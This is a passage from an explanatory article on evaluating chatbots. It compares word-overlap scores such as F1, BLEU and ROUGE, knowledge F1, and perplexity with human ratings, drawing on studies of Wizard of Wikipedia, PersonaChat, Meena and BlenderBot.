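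Kim and colleagues compared Wizard of Wikipedia models by having three people rate each of 100 replies per model for engagingness, again from 1 to 4. On new topics, an earlier model called PostKS and a re-run of the original Wizard of Wikipedia network were only half a point apart on F1 (13.1 and 13.6), but their average ratings were 1.66 and 2.39. On familiar topics, Kim and colleagues' own model beat the re-run network by 1.6 points on F1 (19.3 to 17.7), but their ratings of 2.59 and 2.57 were tied, given a standard error of 0.05. F1 put the three models in the same order as the ratings both times, but the larger F1 gap came with no real difference in ratings, so the size of an F1 gap shouldn't be used to judge how much better one model is.

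### Scores and ratings, reply by reply

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known study of whether overlap scores agree with people's judgments, *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. They used two datasets, casual exchanges on Twitter and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help one another with technical problems on the Ubuntu operating system. For each dataset they collected five replies to each of 20 contexts, which gave 100 replies of very mixed quality. Of the five, one was a random line from elsewhere in the test set, three came from different chatbots, and a person wrote the fifth.

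Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest, then randomly split the remaining 23 into two groups to measure their agreement. Spearman's correlation between the groups' ratings was about 0.95 on both datasets, so the volunteers shared a clear opinion that an automatic score could match.

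They then computed several automatic scores for the same replies, but not unigram F1. The most similar scores were BLEU-1, which is single-word precision with a penalty for short replies, and ROUGE-L, an F score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem. They also tried three scores based on embeddings of single words, and the table includes one that compares the average embedding of each text.

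| Score | Twitter: Spearman | Twitter: Pearson | Ubuntu: Spearman | Ubuntu: Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |

On Ubuntu, no score had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. On Twitter, BLEU-2 had the highest correlation, but the correlations for the two scores related to F1 were too small to distinguish from zero. With only 100 replies, the true Pearson correlation for BLEU-1 on Twitter could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.32, and the range should be a bit wider because the replies come in groups of five. Word overlap could therefore still be weakly related to quality in casual chat, but the relation is nowhere near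 as strong as the agreement between the two groups of people.

Even the BLEU-2 result looks fragile. Liu and colleagues thought it came mostly from the many replies that scored zero. When they removed punctuation and very common words, which shouldn't change a reply's meaning much, Pearson's correlation for BLEU-2 on Twitter fell from 0.39 to 0.13, while for BLEU-1 it rose from 0.13 to 0.21.

A reply can also score low because its length differs from the reference's. Of the Twitter replies, 47 were within about six words of the reference's length and 53 were not. BLEU-1 averaged 0.17 for the first group and 0.10 for the second, a significant difference, but the raters gave them 2.66 and 2.57, which is no real difference. Unigram F1 has the same weakness because its denominator includes the lengths of both texts. A four-word reply that shares three words with a four-word reference scores 0.75,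 but if the reference had eight more words and no further matches, the same reply would score 0.375.

In one example, someone says they have never felt sadder and, when asked why, says it's a long story. The reference reply offers to hear it. A chatbot instead replies "i'm just so happy for you". Raters disliked this reply, but it got high embedding scores, probably because it shares the word "i" with the reference and because the embedding of "happy" is close to that of "welcome", a word in the reference. In another example, made up for the paper, a friend suggests seeing a film, and the reference turns the idea down in favour of something active. The alternative reply enthusiastically agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. It is just as reasonable but shares no words with the reference.

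Liu and colleagues left out perplexity because they wanted scores that don't depend on the model that wrote the reply and that can be computed for each reply. Perplexity meets neither requirement, and it isn't defined for retrieval chatbots, which made up two of their three. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against perplexity, although people sometimes cite it as a general case against automatic scores.

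The study by Liu and colleagues also shows that a score can look convincing without measuring the quality of replies. Before collecting any ratings, they ran five chatbots through the embedding scores, and the newer neural models beat the simpler ones on both datasets, with tiny margins of error. On Ubuntu, for instance, a neural model called HRED had an embedding average of 0.580 and a simpler neural network had 0.130, each give or take 0.003. Yet on Ubuntu none of the embedding scores had any detectable relation to people's ratings of the replies. The margin of error shows only that the score would come out about the same on another sample of contexts.

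These correlations are for single replies, though, and a score that judges single replies poorly can still rank whole chatbots correctly, as in the earlier invented example with three chatbots. Liu and colleagues did not check whether people ranked the five chatbots in the same order as the embedding scores did. Their results are strong evidence against using overlap to choose between two replies, but weaker evidence against using it to choose between two chatbots. The ConvAI2 finalists provide more direct evidence about comparing chatbots, but there were only a handful of them.

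### A re-evaluation in 2026

Zhang and Traum re-tested LAPDOG, a chatbot published in 2023 that builds on PersonaChat. PersonaChat's character sentences reveal little, and LAPDOG tries to make up for this by retrieving short stories that fit the character. Its replies can then draw on both the sentences and the stories. Its developers trained it partly on F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L and reported that it beat a baseline without the stories on all three.

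When Zhang and Traum ran the original code, they got the same pattern of results, but they also found that the code had dropped some turns from the conversations and given others to the wrong speaker. One training example kept only the second, fourth, sixth and seventh lines of a chat, so an answer about Taylor Swift appeared without the question about country music that had led to it. After such cuts, even the reference reply may not make sense, so Zhang and Traum retrained both systems on complete conversations from the ConvAI2 data.

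The evaluation compared three replies to each of 20 randomly chosen test conversations: one from LAPDOG, one from the baseline and the person's original reply. Two people, an author and a master's student, rated the replies from 1 to 5 and ranked them without knowing the source of each. Two language models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did the same task.

| Reply from | F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Average rating from people | Average rating from language models |
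|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.23 | 8.03 | 19.75 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| LAPDOG | 18.06 | 6.56 | 19.27 | 2.45 | 2.40 |
| Original speaker | – | – | – | 3.85 | 4.08 |

LAPDOG kept a small lead of 0.83 points on F1 but fell behind the baseline on BLEU and ROUGE-L. Judged by F1 alone, it would have counted as an improvement. But all four raters, two people and two language models, gave the baseline a higher average rating, by 0.60 points (the second person), 0.30 (o1), 0.15 (the first person) and 0.10 (DeepSeek-R1). The first person's average ranking put LAPDOG slightly ahead. These gaps were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that LAPDOG is worse than the baseline. But in these 20 conversations, the F1 gain didn't come with a clear improvement in the judgments of people or language models. All four raters put the original speakers well ahead of both systems,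 and that difference was significant.

Zhang and Traum calculated Pearson correlations between raters, and between raters and scores, over the 40 replies from the two systems. The two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.56. F1 had correlations of 0.07 and 0.17 with the same two people, and 0.09 and 0.13 with the language models. The correlation between the two people is much lower than the 0.95 in Liu and colleagues' study because that figure compares the averages of two groups, and averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. Even so, F1 correlated with each person's ratings much less than the other person's ratings did. For the first rater, the gap between 0.56 and 0.07 was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

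The correlations were less consistent when Zhang and Traum looked at one system at a time. F1's correlation with the second rater's ratings was 0.41 for LAPDOG's 20 replies and −0.03 for the baseline's 20. Twenty replies are too few to estimate either correlation reliably. The study also had only two human raters, and they agreed only weakly on the original speakers' replies (0.22).

The language models' ratings had correlations of 0.31 to 0.57 with the human ratings, roughly the same as between the two people. Zhang and Traum concluded that the models and people were statistically indistinguishable as raters, but one of their own tests goes against this. DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.31 with the second human rater, significantly lower than the 0.56 between the two people (p = 0.035). DeepSeek-R1's correlation was also not significantly higher than F1's correlation with the same rater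 (0.17). OpenAI's o1 did better, with correlations of 0.55 with the second rater and 0.49 with the first. The study covered only two models, two people and 20 conversations, so it supports testing language models further as judges, but not replacing people with them.

### What knowledge F1 adds

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, F1 is misleading partly because it mixes up whether the model used the right information with whether it phrased the reply like the reference. Shuster and colleagues separate the two with knowledge F1, which scores the reply against the sentence that the wizard marked. The results below are for BART, a general-purpose language model with 400 million parameters, on familiar topics.

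| Text scored | F1 | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The wizard's own reply | 100 | 35.9 |
| The wizard's Wikipedia sentence, pasted in | 35.9 | 100 |
| BART with no access to Wikipedia | 21.0 | 17.7 |
| BART with a search over all of Wikipedia | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| BART with the wizard's sentence supplied | 39.1 | 61.2 |

Supplying the wizard's sentence nearly doubles BART's F1, from 21.0 to 39.1. Searching Wikipedia, which can turn up good information that differs from the wizard's, adds only 1.5 points. So F1 on this dataset depends heavily on whether the model happened to talk about the same fact as the wizard. Copying the wizard's sentence as the reply, with no attempt at conversation, scores 35.9, while none of the published systems that had to find their own information scored above 26.

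Knowledge F1 can reveal differences in factual accuracy that F1 misses. Shuster and colleagues had members of their lab judge 100 replies from each of several models on unfamiliar topics. BART without Wikipedia made false statements in 68.2% of its replies. With retrieval, the rate fell to between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the design. In one design, retrieving 25 documents instead of five raised F1 on the validation data from 22.0 to 22.7 but lowered knowledge F1 from 25.5 to 22.3. The judges found false statements in 19.8% of replies with 25 documents and 7.9% with five, so choosing by F1 would have favored the less accurate version.

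However, the same judges rated BART without Wikipedia as engaging in 85.5% of cases, more often than any version with retrieval, even though its knowledge F1 was the lowest.

Knowledge F1 also has F1's basic fault, because it still compares a reply with one person's choice. A reply that uses a different but equally suitable fact scores low, just as a reply with different wording does under F1. Paranjape and colleagues, who also worked on Wizard of Wikipedia, describe the wizard's passage as an arbitrary choice among those that suit the conversation. Their best search system put the wizard's passage first 41.1% of the time when it searched with the conversation alone, and 72.4% when the query also included the wizard's reply. Kim and colleagues' test with people showed the same pattern.

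We can use that test for a rough estimate of what a new person would score if they took over from the wizard. Suppose they choose the wizard's sentence 17% of the time, as often as the annotators guessed it without the reply, and that their reply then has a knowledge F1 of 36, like the wizard's own. The rest of the time they use another sentence. Kim and colleagues' random baseline, which uses a sentence picked at random from the pool, has an F1 of about 8 with the wizard's reply, so let us say that a reply based on a different sentence also scores 8. The average is then

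$$0.17\times 36+0.83\times 8\approx 13$$

The estimated score of 13 is below the 17.7 of BART with no access to Wikipedia, which often gets facts wrong. The estimate is crude because the 17% comes from only 20 dialogues, and the people in them were guessing the wizard's choice rather than making their own. It is also probably too low, because people pick sentences that suit the topic, and these share more words with the wizard's sentence than random ones do. Still, a capable person could plausibly score no higher than a chatbot that makes things up.

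Two variants of F1 try to remove the advantage of common words. Rare F1, from Shuster and colleagues, counts only words from the less frequent half of the text in the dataset. Novel-F1, from Paranjape and colleagues, leaves out frequent words and words that already appear in the conversation. Either would correctly give "i am you to do and your is like" a score near zero. But the words that remain, such as "Naples" and "Hawaiian", depend most on which fact a person chose. A good reply that uses a different fact loses even the few points it would have got for "is" and "you".

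A high knowledge F1 doesn't always mean that a model uses knowledge as people do, either. Shuster and colleagues also tested BART on CMU_DoG, a dataset of conversations about films in which one speaker could read a passage about the film. The human replies had a knowledge F1 of 5.21, since people chatting about a film rarely repeat much of what they have read. BART scored higher even without a passage, at 6.6, and reached 8.2 with retrieval and 8.6 with the right passage supplied.

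## What can perplexity reveal when many replies are valid?

A string of common words can outscore a person on unigram F1, but not on perplexity. However many good replies there are, no model can get a lower perplexity, averaged over enough contexts, than one that gives each reply the same probability that people do.

### Entropy and divergence

Let p(r|c) again be the probability that a person gives reply r in context c, and let q(r|c) be the probability that a model gives to the same reply. The model's log loss on a recorded reply is −log q(r|c), in bits if we use base 2. We can split it into −log p(r|c) and log(p(r|c)/q(r|c)). Averaging both parts over the replies that people give, and leaving out the "|c" for brevity, we get

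$$\underbrace{-\sum_r p(r)\log_2 q(r)}_{\text{expected log loss}}=\underbrace{-\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_r p(r)\log_2\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The entropy depends only on how varied people's replies are, so it is the same for every model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the model's probabilities match people's exactly, and positive otherwise.

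The next table applies the formula to the seven replies to "I love pizza".

| Model | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each reply the probability that people give it | 2.77 | 0 | 2.77 |
| Gives all seven replies the same probability | 2.77 | 0.03 | 2.81 |
| Gives "Pizza comes from Naples, you know." 94% and every other reply 1% | 2.77 | 2.56 | 5.33 |

Always giving the Naples reply had a higher F1 than replying the way people in the example do, 0.31 to 0.21. Log loss correctly ranks the humanlike replies higher. A model that was certain to say "You know pizza in Naples is pepperoni", the false sentence with the best F1, would assign zero probability to everything people actually say, so its loss would be infinite.

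When we compare two models on the same replies, the entropy cancels and only the difference in divergence remains. For example, perplexities of 20 and 22 differ by log₂(22/20), or 0.14 bits per token, so the second model has 2.75 bits more divergence over a 20-token reply. One reference reply per context is enough, as long as there are many contexts. Each reference is a random draw from what people might have said, so it adds noise to the average without biasing it.

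A perplexity score on its own is much less informative, because nobody knows the entropy of human conversation on a given dataset. A perplexity of 40 could be nearly as good as possible on one dataset and poor on another.

Perplexity is a natural score for researchers who want models to imitate people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), for instance, compares a model's perplexity on human replies with its perplexity on its own replies. If perplexity is high on the human replies and low on the model's own, the model is consistent with itself but fits people badly.

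Even in this best case, perplexity depends on wording that may not matter to anyone. Suppose the listener in the child care call says "uh-huh", "yeah" and "um-hum" equally often. A model that gives each a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.58 bits. A model that gives "uh-huh" 98% and the others 1% each has an average loss of 4.44 bits, though the caller would hardly notice the difference. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) proved that any score that gives its best value only to the true distribution over exact texts must depend on how a model divides its probability among texts that amount to the same answer.

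### How little nonsense costs

The divergence weights each reply by how often people give it. If a model puts probability on replies that nobody would give, its loss goes up only because less probability is left for the others. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explained how small this effect can be for image models, using an argument they credited to van den Oord and Dambre. If an excellent model is mixed with random noise so that 99% of the pictures it produces are noise, its average log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 in natural-log units. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, log-likelihoods can differ by thousands between models.

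The same argument works for a chatbot. Suppose that before each reply it speaks sensibly with probability λ, using the probabilities q(r), and otherwise produces nonsense with probabilities n(r). The mixture gives a reference reply the probability

$$m(r)=\lambda\,q(r)+(1-\lambda)\,n(r)\;\ge\;\lambda\,q(r)$$

so its loss is at most log₂(1/λ) bits higher than the sensible model's. The perplexity spreads that cost over all the tokens in the reply.

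| Share of replies that are nonsense | Extra loss per reply, at most | Rise in perplexity, 20-token replies | Rise in perplexity, 10-token replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 3.3 bits | 12% | 26% |
| 99% | 6.6 bits | 26% | 58% |

The penalty is this small because of teacher forcing. At the first token of the reference reply, the 50% model gives half its probability to nonsense, which adds about one bit to its loss. But the scoring program then feeds in the real token, and after a few sensible words, nearly all the probability comes from the sensible half. The program never scores the nonsense the model would generate on its own.

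Gaps of this size occur in published comparisons. Two versions of a Wizard of Wikipedia model had perplexities of 84.8 and 88.5 on new topics. If replies averaged 20 tokens, the one with the lower perplexity could have produced nonsense half the time and still scored better, with a perplexity of at most 87.8. In ConvAI2, Hugging Face's entry had a perplexity of 16.28, and the next best finalist had 29.01. At 12 tokens per reply, Hugging Face's chatbot could have produced nonsense in 99 replies out of 100 and still had the lowest perplexity, at about 24.

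A model can also have terrible perplexity and produce excellent output. Theis and colleagues give the example of a model that stores its training images and adds imperceptible noise to them. Every picture it produces looks real, but it gives new pictures almost no probability. A chatbot that picked from 100,000 good replies written by people would have the same problem, since most of the test replies wouldn't be among them. If we mixed this chatbot with an ordinary one, so that 99% of replies came from the stored list, the log loss would again be less than 7 bits per reply above the ordinary model's. For 20-token replies, this mixture and the babbler would both have perplexities at most 26% above the ordinary model's.

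Perplexity can't rule out a chatbot that babbles half the time, but real models may not behave this badly, and anyone who read ten of the chatbot's replies would notice. Theis and colleagues mention an experiment in which image models with a higher likelihood fooled human observers more often. However, all of those models had learned by minimising the same divergence, and the pictures were small patches. They thought the correlation might disappear with a different set of models. So a lower perplexity is better evidence when the two chatbots have the same design and training than when they have little in common.

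### The cost of committing to one fact

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, perplexity also depends on how a model handles the choice between facts. Suppose two facts are equally likely to come up, and a 20-token reference reply has a negative log-likelihood of 20 bits when the model is given the right fact and 60 bits when it is given the wrong one.

One way to build the model is to have it choose a single fact and then write. It will match the person's choice half the time, so its average loss is 40 bits, or 2 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 4. Alternatively, the model can average its probabilities over both facts:

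$$\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-20}+\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-60}\approx 2^{-21}$$

Now every reply takes about 21 bits to encode, whichever fact the person used, and the perplexity is about 2.1. Yet both models are equally good at turning a fact into a reply. In a conversation each model has to use one fact anyway, so the other person would have no reason to prefer the model with half the perplexity.

Averaging over the two facts here adds only one bit of loss, and the penalty stays small with many more facts. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 67 or so sentences in a wizard's pool would lose about 6 bits by not knowing which one the wizard used, which raises the perplexity of a 20-token reply by about 23%. Perplexity therefore gives little credit for choosing facts sensibly, since a model that knew exactly which sentence the wizard would use would gain no more than those 6 bits over one that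 spread its probability evenly.

In the Wizard of Wikipedia comparisons, Dinan and colleagues passed only the highest-scoring sentence to the part of the grounded model that writes the reply, and Kim and colleagues did the same at test time. The ungrounded model in the table below is a Transformer, the standard type of language-model network, with no access to Wikipedia. The last column shows which vocabulary each model used.

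| Model | Perplexity, familiar topics | Perplexity, new topics | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 41.8 | 87.0 | Original |
| Original grounded model | 63.5 | 97.3 | Original |
| Original grounded model, given the wizard's sentence | 23.1 | 32.8 | Original |
| Dinan and colleagues' best grounded model | 46.5 | 84.8 | Original |
| Original grounded model, re-run | 53.2 | 137.8 | BERT's |
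| Kim and colleagues' model | 52.0 | 81.4 | BERT's |

On familiar topics, the ungrounded model had the lowest perplexity of all the models that weren't given the wizard's sentence. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to its general, simple replies, which may suit perplexity, while the grounded models risk picking the wrong knowledge. The first part of that explanation is slightly off, because perplexity doesn't depend on the replies a model writes. The ungrounded model does well because it spreads its probability over many ordinary continuations instead of concentrating it on one sentence. Conversation partners still rated it below Dinan and colleagues' best grounded model.

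Results from the original grounded model give a rough idea of how much a wrong choice raises perplexity. On familiar topics, the model picked the wizard's sentence 22.5% of the time. Its perplexity was 23.1 when it was given that sentence and 63.5 when it had to choose one itself. If the turns where it chose correctly were otherwise typical, its perplexity on the remaining turns must have been about 85, twice that of the model with no facts.

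Dinan and colleagues also found that they could lower perplexity by training a model to rely less on its chosen sentence. Their best grounded model uses one network to choose the sentence and another to write the reply. During training, they sometimes hid the sentence from the second network so that bad choices would affect it less. On familiar topics, this cut perplexity from 54.8 to 46.5 but raised F1 only from 18.6 to 18.9.

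The order partly changes on new topics, where Kim and colleagues' model and Dinan and colleagues' best one both beat the ungrounded model. A likely reason is that new topics bring names and terms that were rare or absent in the ungrounded model's training data, and a Wikipedia sentence from the right article contains some of them even if the wizard used a different sentence. Another of Kim and colleagues' comparisons supports this. When they let a grounded model copy words directly from its chosen sentence, its perplexity fell from 113.2 to 83.4 on new topics, but only from 54.6 to 52.2 on familiar ones. The model was hardly any better at picking the wizard's sentence on new topics (14.4% against 14.1%), so the gain came from the words themselves. These are single figures with no margins of error, but a drop of 30 points is large.

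Retrieval can also lower perplexity when a model draws on several texts instead of one. Shuster and colleagues had the chatbot BlenderBot retrieve five documents and average its next-token probabilities over them. Its perplexity on Wizard of Wikipedia fell from 11.2 without retrieval to 9.0 with it. Their system had a stronger retriever and much more pretraining than the 2018 models, so averaging is only one possible reason retrieval helped.

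### When perplexities can't be compared

The entropy cancels only if both models score the same replies, split into the same tokens. When Kim and colleagues re-ran the original grounded model with BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, its perplexity fell by ten points on familiar topics and rose by forty on new ones. Some of that change may come from retraining rather than the new vocabulary.

The ungrounded model's perplexity of 41.8 used the original vocabulary, while Kim and colleagues' 52.0 used BERT's, and that difference alone could produce a gap of this size. Dinan and colleagues' own comparison is safer because all of their generative models split words into pieces by the same method. In that comparison, the ungrounded model still had the lower perplexity on familiar topics, 41.8 to 46.5.

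A common remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The two models in the earlier example, which split one reply into five and ten tokens, had perplexities of 3.5 and 1.9. Both had a total loss of 9 bits, so their bits per byte are equal.

Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that bits per byte isn't neutral between tokenisers either. They scored untrained models that gave every token the same probability. On English web text, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Tokenisers learn to turn common strings into single tokens, so even equal probabilities favour common text. This advantage should count if we want to know which complete system predicts people's replies better, but not if we want to know which network learned more.

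They also compared language models that had the same 24-layer design and training documents but used 85 different tokenisers. The tests covered grammar, mathematics and programming, but not conversation. Correlations between bits per byte and test scores ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. If bits per byte predicted the scores well, the correlations would be strongly negative, because models with fewer bits per byte should score better.

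Retrieval chatbots have no perplexity, so Dinan and colleagues measured how often they ranked the wizard's real reply first among 100 candidates, the other 99 being random. Access to Wikipedia raised this from 79.0% to 86.8% on familiar topics, but made the original generative model's perplexity worse. The retrieval model combined all the sentences in the pool, weighted by relevance, instead of choosing one. Its test was also easier, since recognising the topic is often enough to reject a random reply. The two results can't be compared directly. People liked the retrieval models best.

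Many of the strongest current chatbots do assign probabilities to words, but their developers don't release them:

- In *OpenAI's Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, the company tells them to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have switched the model's reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that.
- Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log-probabilities, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the field as always empty.
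- Google returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro and stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro. On the company's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked whether this was a bug. The reply was that the models were working as intended.

Perplexity needs the probability of a reply that someone else wrote, but *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) points out that some closed systems return log-probabilities only for text the model itself generated. Supplying the reference reply a few words at a time and looking up each real next token in the model's list of likely ones would only partly solve this, because that list had 20 entries for GPT-4o and only five for GPT-5.2. The missing tokens would be the surprising ones, which affect perplexity most. So perplexity on human replies is mostly limited to models whose weights researchers can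 download.

Finally, p(r|c) describes the people who wrote the test replies, so the model that imitates them most closely, bad habits included, gets the best possible perplexity. The wizards in Wizard of Wikipedia were crowdworkers told to discuss a topic eagerly with a curious stranger and to make the facts fun. They could read only the opening paragraphs of a few articles and the first ten sentences of the article on the topic. As with F1 on PersonaChat, a model trained on other conversations by the same crowdworkers has an advantage. A chatbot that brought up something better from further down the article would have a higher (worse) perplexity, because it would put probability on replies that the wizards were unlikely to give.

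## Do models with lower perplexity hold better conversations?

A chatbot that produces nonsense half the time can have lower perplexity than a sensible one, but nobody deliberately builds chatbots like that. Among real chatbots, perplexity has sometimes agreed with people's ratings almost perfectly and sometimes hardly at all. The agreement is best when the chatbots differ only in size and training, and much worse when they also differ in how they turn probabilities into replies.

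### The case for perplexity

The strongest evidence for perplexity comes from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena. Google trained the 2.6-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words of social media conversations, solely to minimize perplexity.

Crowdworkers first judged whether each of Meena's replies made sense in context, and said no if anything seemed confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If a reply made sense, they then judged whether it was specific to that context. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, since it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply about Roger Federer is both sensible and specific. A chatbot's overall score, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), is the average of its percentage of sensible replies and its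 percentage of specific ones.

The second question is meant to catch dull chatbots. To test it, the researchers wrote a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit. But none of the program's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were, so the program's SSA was 35% and DialoGPT's was 51%.

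The researchers ran two kinds of test. In the static test, each version of Meena replied to the same 1,477 contexts of one to three turns, and five crowdworkers labelled each reply. In the interactive test, crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version, on any topic and 14 to 28 turns long, and labelled its replies as they went.

The versions differed in number of layers and attention heads, training time, and type of Transformer. Some learned from another model's predictions instead of directly from the recorded text. But all used the same training conversations and the same decoding method, which sampled 20 replies and output the most probable one.

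In the static test, perplexity had an R² of 0.93 with sensibleness and 0.94 with both specificity and SSA. In the interactive test, its R² with SSA was 0.93. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line fit accounts for, and these values correspond to Pearson correlations of about −0.96 or −0.97 (negative because ratings rose as perplexity fell). The researchers were surprised, since earlier work had found that automatic scores such as BLEU correlated poorly with people's ratings. The result also looks repeatable, because when they evaluated the best version seven times with newly sampled replies, its SSA had a standard deviation of two points in the static test and one point in the interactive test.

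The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an interactive SSA of 72%, while people chatting with one another scored 86%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that a model with a low enough perplexity might reach the human score, but said it was unclear whether the trend would continue below the values they tested. One reason to doubt that it would is that the variety of people's replies limits how low perplexity can go, and nobody knows how far below 10.2 that limit is.

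### What a correlation within one family can show

Every point on Meena's line is a version of Meena. Extra layers or longer training probably improve many things at once, including how well a model predicts people's replies and how rarely it contradicts itself. The researchers found that replies like "I like pizza, but I don't like it" were common in versions with worse perplexity and much rarer in the best one. So perplexity was a good measure of this particular chatbot's progress in training. That's very useful for a team deciding whether to add layers or train for another week, because the alternative is to collect 7,385 labels for each version.

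Even within the family, perplexity may not separate two similar models. Suppose the versions' SSA scores had a standard deviation of 8 points. With an R² of 0.93, a typical version's score would be √0.07 × 8, or about 2 points, from the fitted line. If perplexity predicted that one version was 2 points better than another, the ratings would put them in the opposite order about a quarter of the time. Some of this error would come from noise in the ratings, so perplexity might predict the versions' true scores better.

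The correlation is even weaker evidence for comparing chatbots from different families. Adiwardana and colleagues also measured the interactive SSA of Mitsuku and Cleverbot (56% each), DialoGPT (48%) and XiaoIce (31%). Their graph shows these scores as reference lines, without a perplexity for any of the four chatbots. So the study provides no evidence that perplexity can rank chatbots that learned from different data or work in different ways, though a claim like "our model beats theirs" depends on that kind of ranking.

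The same paper contains a counterexample. The researchers took the version of Meena with a perplexity of 10.2 and changed only its decoding, which raised its SSA from 72% to 74%. SSA rose to 79% after they added a rule that rejected candidate replies repeating an earlier turn, though a safety filter was also running by then. Before the rule, about a third of the conversations had contained such repetition towards the end. Together, these changes closed half of the gap to the human score without changing the model's perplexity.

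### Same perplexity, different conversations

Later that year, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, more thoroughly tested the effect of decoding. They built the chatbot now known as BlenderBot in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. They trained each on Reddit and then on four smaller datasets, including ConvAI2 and Wizard of Wikipedia. The middle model has roughly the same design as Meena.

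Crowdworkers had 100 conversations with each version. Evaluators then read two whole conversations side by side, one with BlenderBot and one with Meena. They chose either the chatbot they would prefer to talk to for a long time, which the researchers called engagingness, or the one that sounded more human. The last column of the next table shows the comparison with a conversation between two people.

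| The 2.7-billion model with | Average reply (tokens) | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena | More engaging than a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no minimum length | 9.5 | 50% | 46% | 21% |
| Beam search, at least 20 tokens | 21.3 | 75% | 65% | 49% |

Both rows describe the same model with the same perplexity. The only difference is that replies in the second row had to be at least 20 tokens long. The model tied with Meena on engagingness without this minimum, but when the minimum was applied, evaluators preferred the model to Meena three times out of four.

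Reply length seems to be the reason. Meena's replies averaged 10.4 tokens, while people talking to each other averaged 18.0. People also wrote longer messages to the BlenderBot with the minimum length, 16.3 tokens against 11.3, which Roller and colleagues took as a sign that they were more interested. Evaluators also compared conversations in which the model talked to itself. Against the model with no minimum length, a minimum of five tokens won 52% of comparisons, 10 won 68%, 20 won 83% and 40 won 82%. The researchers thought that very short replies made the model seem uninterested and that very long ones made it seem to waffle.

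BlenderBot's win over Meena is less certain than the difference between the two rows. Google employees held the Meena conversations knowing which chatbot they were talking to (some greeted it by name), and Google removed toxic conversations before releasing the rest. Both issues affect the two rows equally, because both versions of BlenderBot were compared with the same Meena conversations.

Lower perplexity also brought no visible improvement between the middle and largest sizes of BlenderBot. Averaged over the four smaller datasets, the largest model had a perplexity of 8.59 and the middle one had 8.98. But the largest won only 67% of its engagingness comparisons with Meena, against 75% for the middle one, and the two were about equal on humanness (66% and 65%). When evaluators compared the two models directly, they preferred the middle one 56% of the time. With about 140 comparisons, as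 in the self-chat tests, a result of 56% could easily be luck, so this doesn't show that the largest model was worse.

Roller and colleagues had a similar problem with a version that retrieved a stored human reply and then wrote its own with that reply in view. In the 90-million-parameter model, this raised perplexity from 13.76 to 14.16. People still preferred it to the ordinary version by a statistically significant margin when neither had a minimum reply length. With the minimum length, the preference shrank to 56% and was no longer significant. They concluded that they couldn't choose between the two designs using automatic scores alone.

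Some of their results do link lower perplexity with better conversation. When the 2.7-billion model was trained only on Reddit, its average perplexity on the four datasets was 13.71, and it won 53% of engagingness comparisons with Meena. Training it on the four datasets lowered its perplexity to 8.98 and raised its win rate to 75%. As with Meena, the researchers changed the training and kept the decoding the same.

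A year earlier, *Sketch-Fill-A-R* (Shum, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reported a comparison that also separates the two effects. Its PersonaChat model first writes a reply with blanks, such as "that is great! i love to ___ and ___", then fills them with words from its character sentences. Some versions filled the blanks with a network. Others tried many fillings and kept the one with the highest probability under a separate language model. Five judges looked at each of 100 conversations and chose between the new model's reply and that of an older model, which had a perplexity of 34.54.

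| How the model filled the blanks | Perplexity | Judges who preferred it to the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 26.75 | 24% |
| Network, with attention | 24.17 | 21% |
| Most probable filling | 26.74 | 55% |
| Most probable filling, with attention | 24.99 | 53% |

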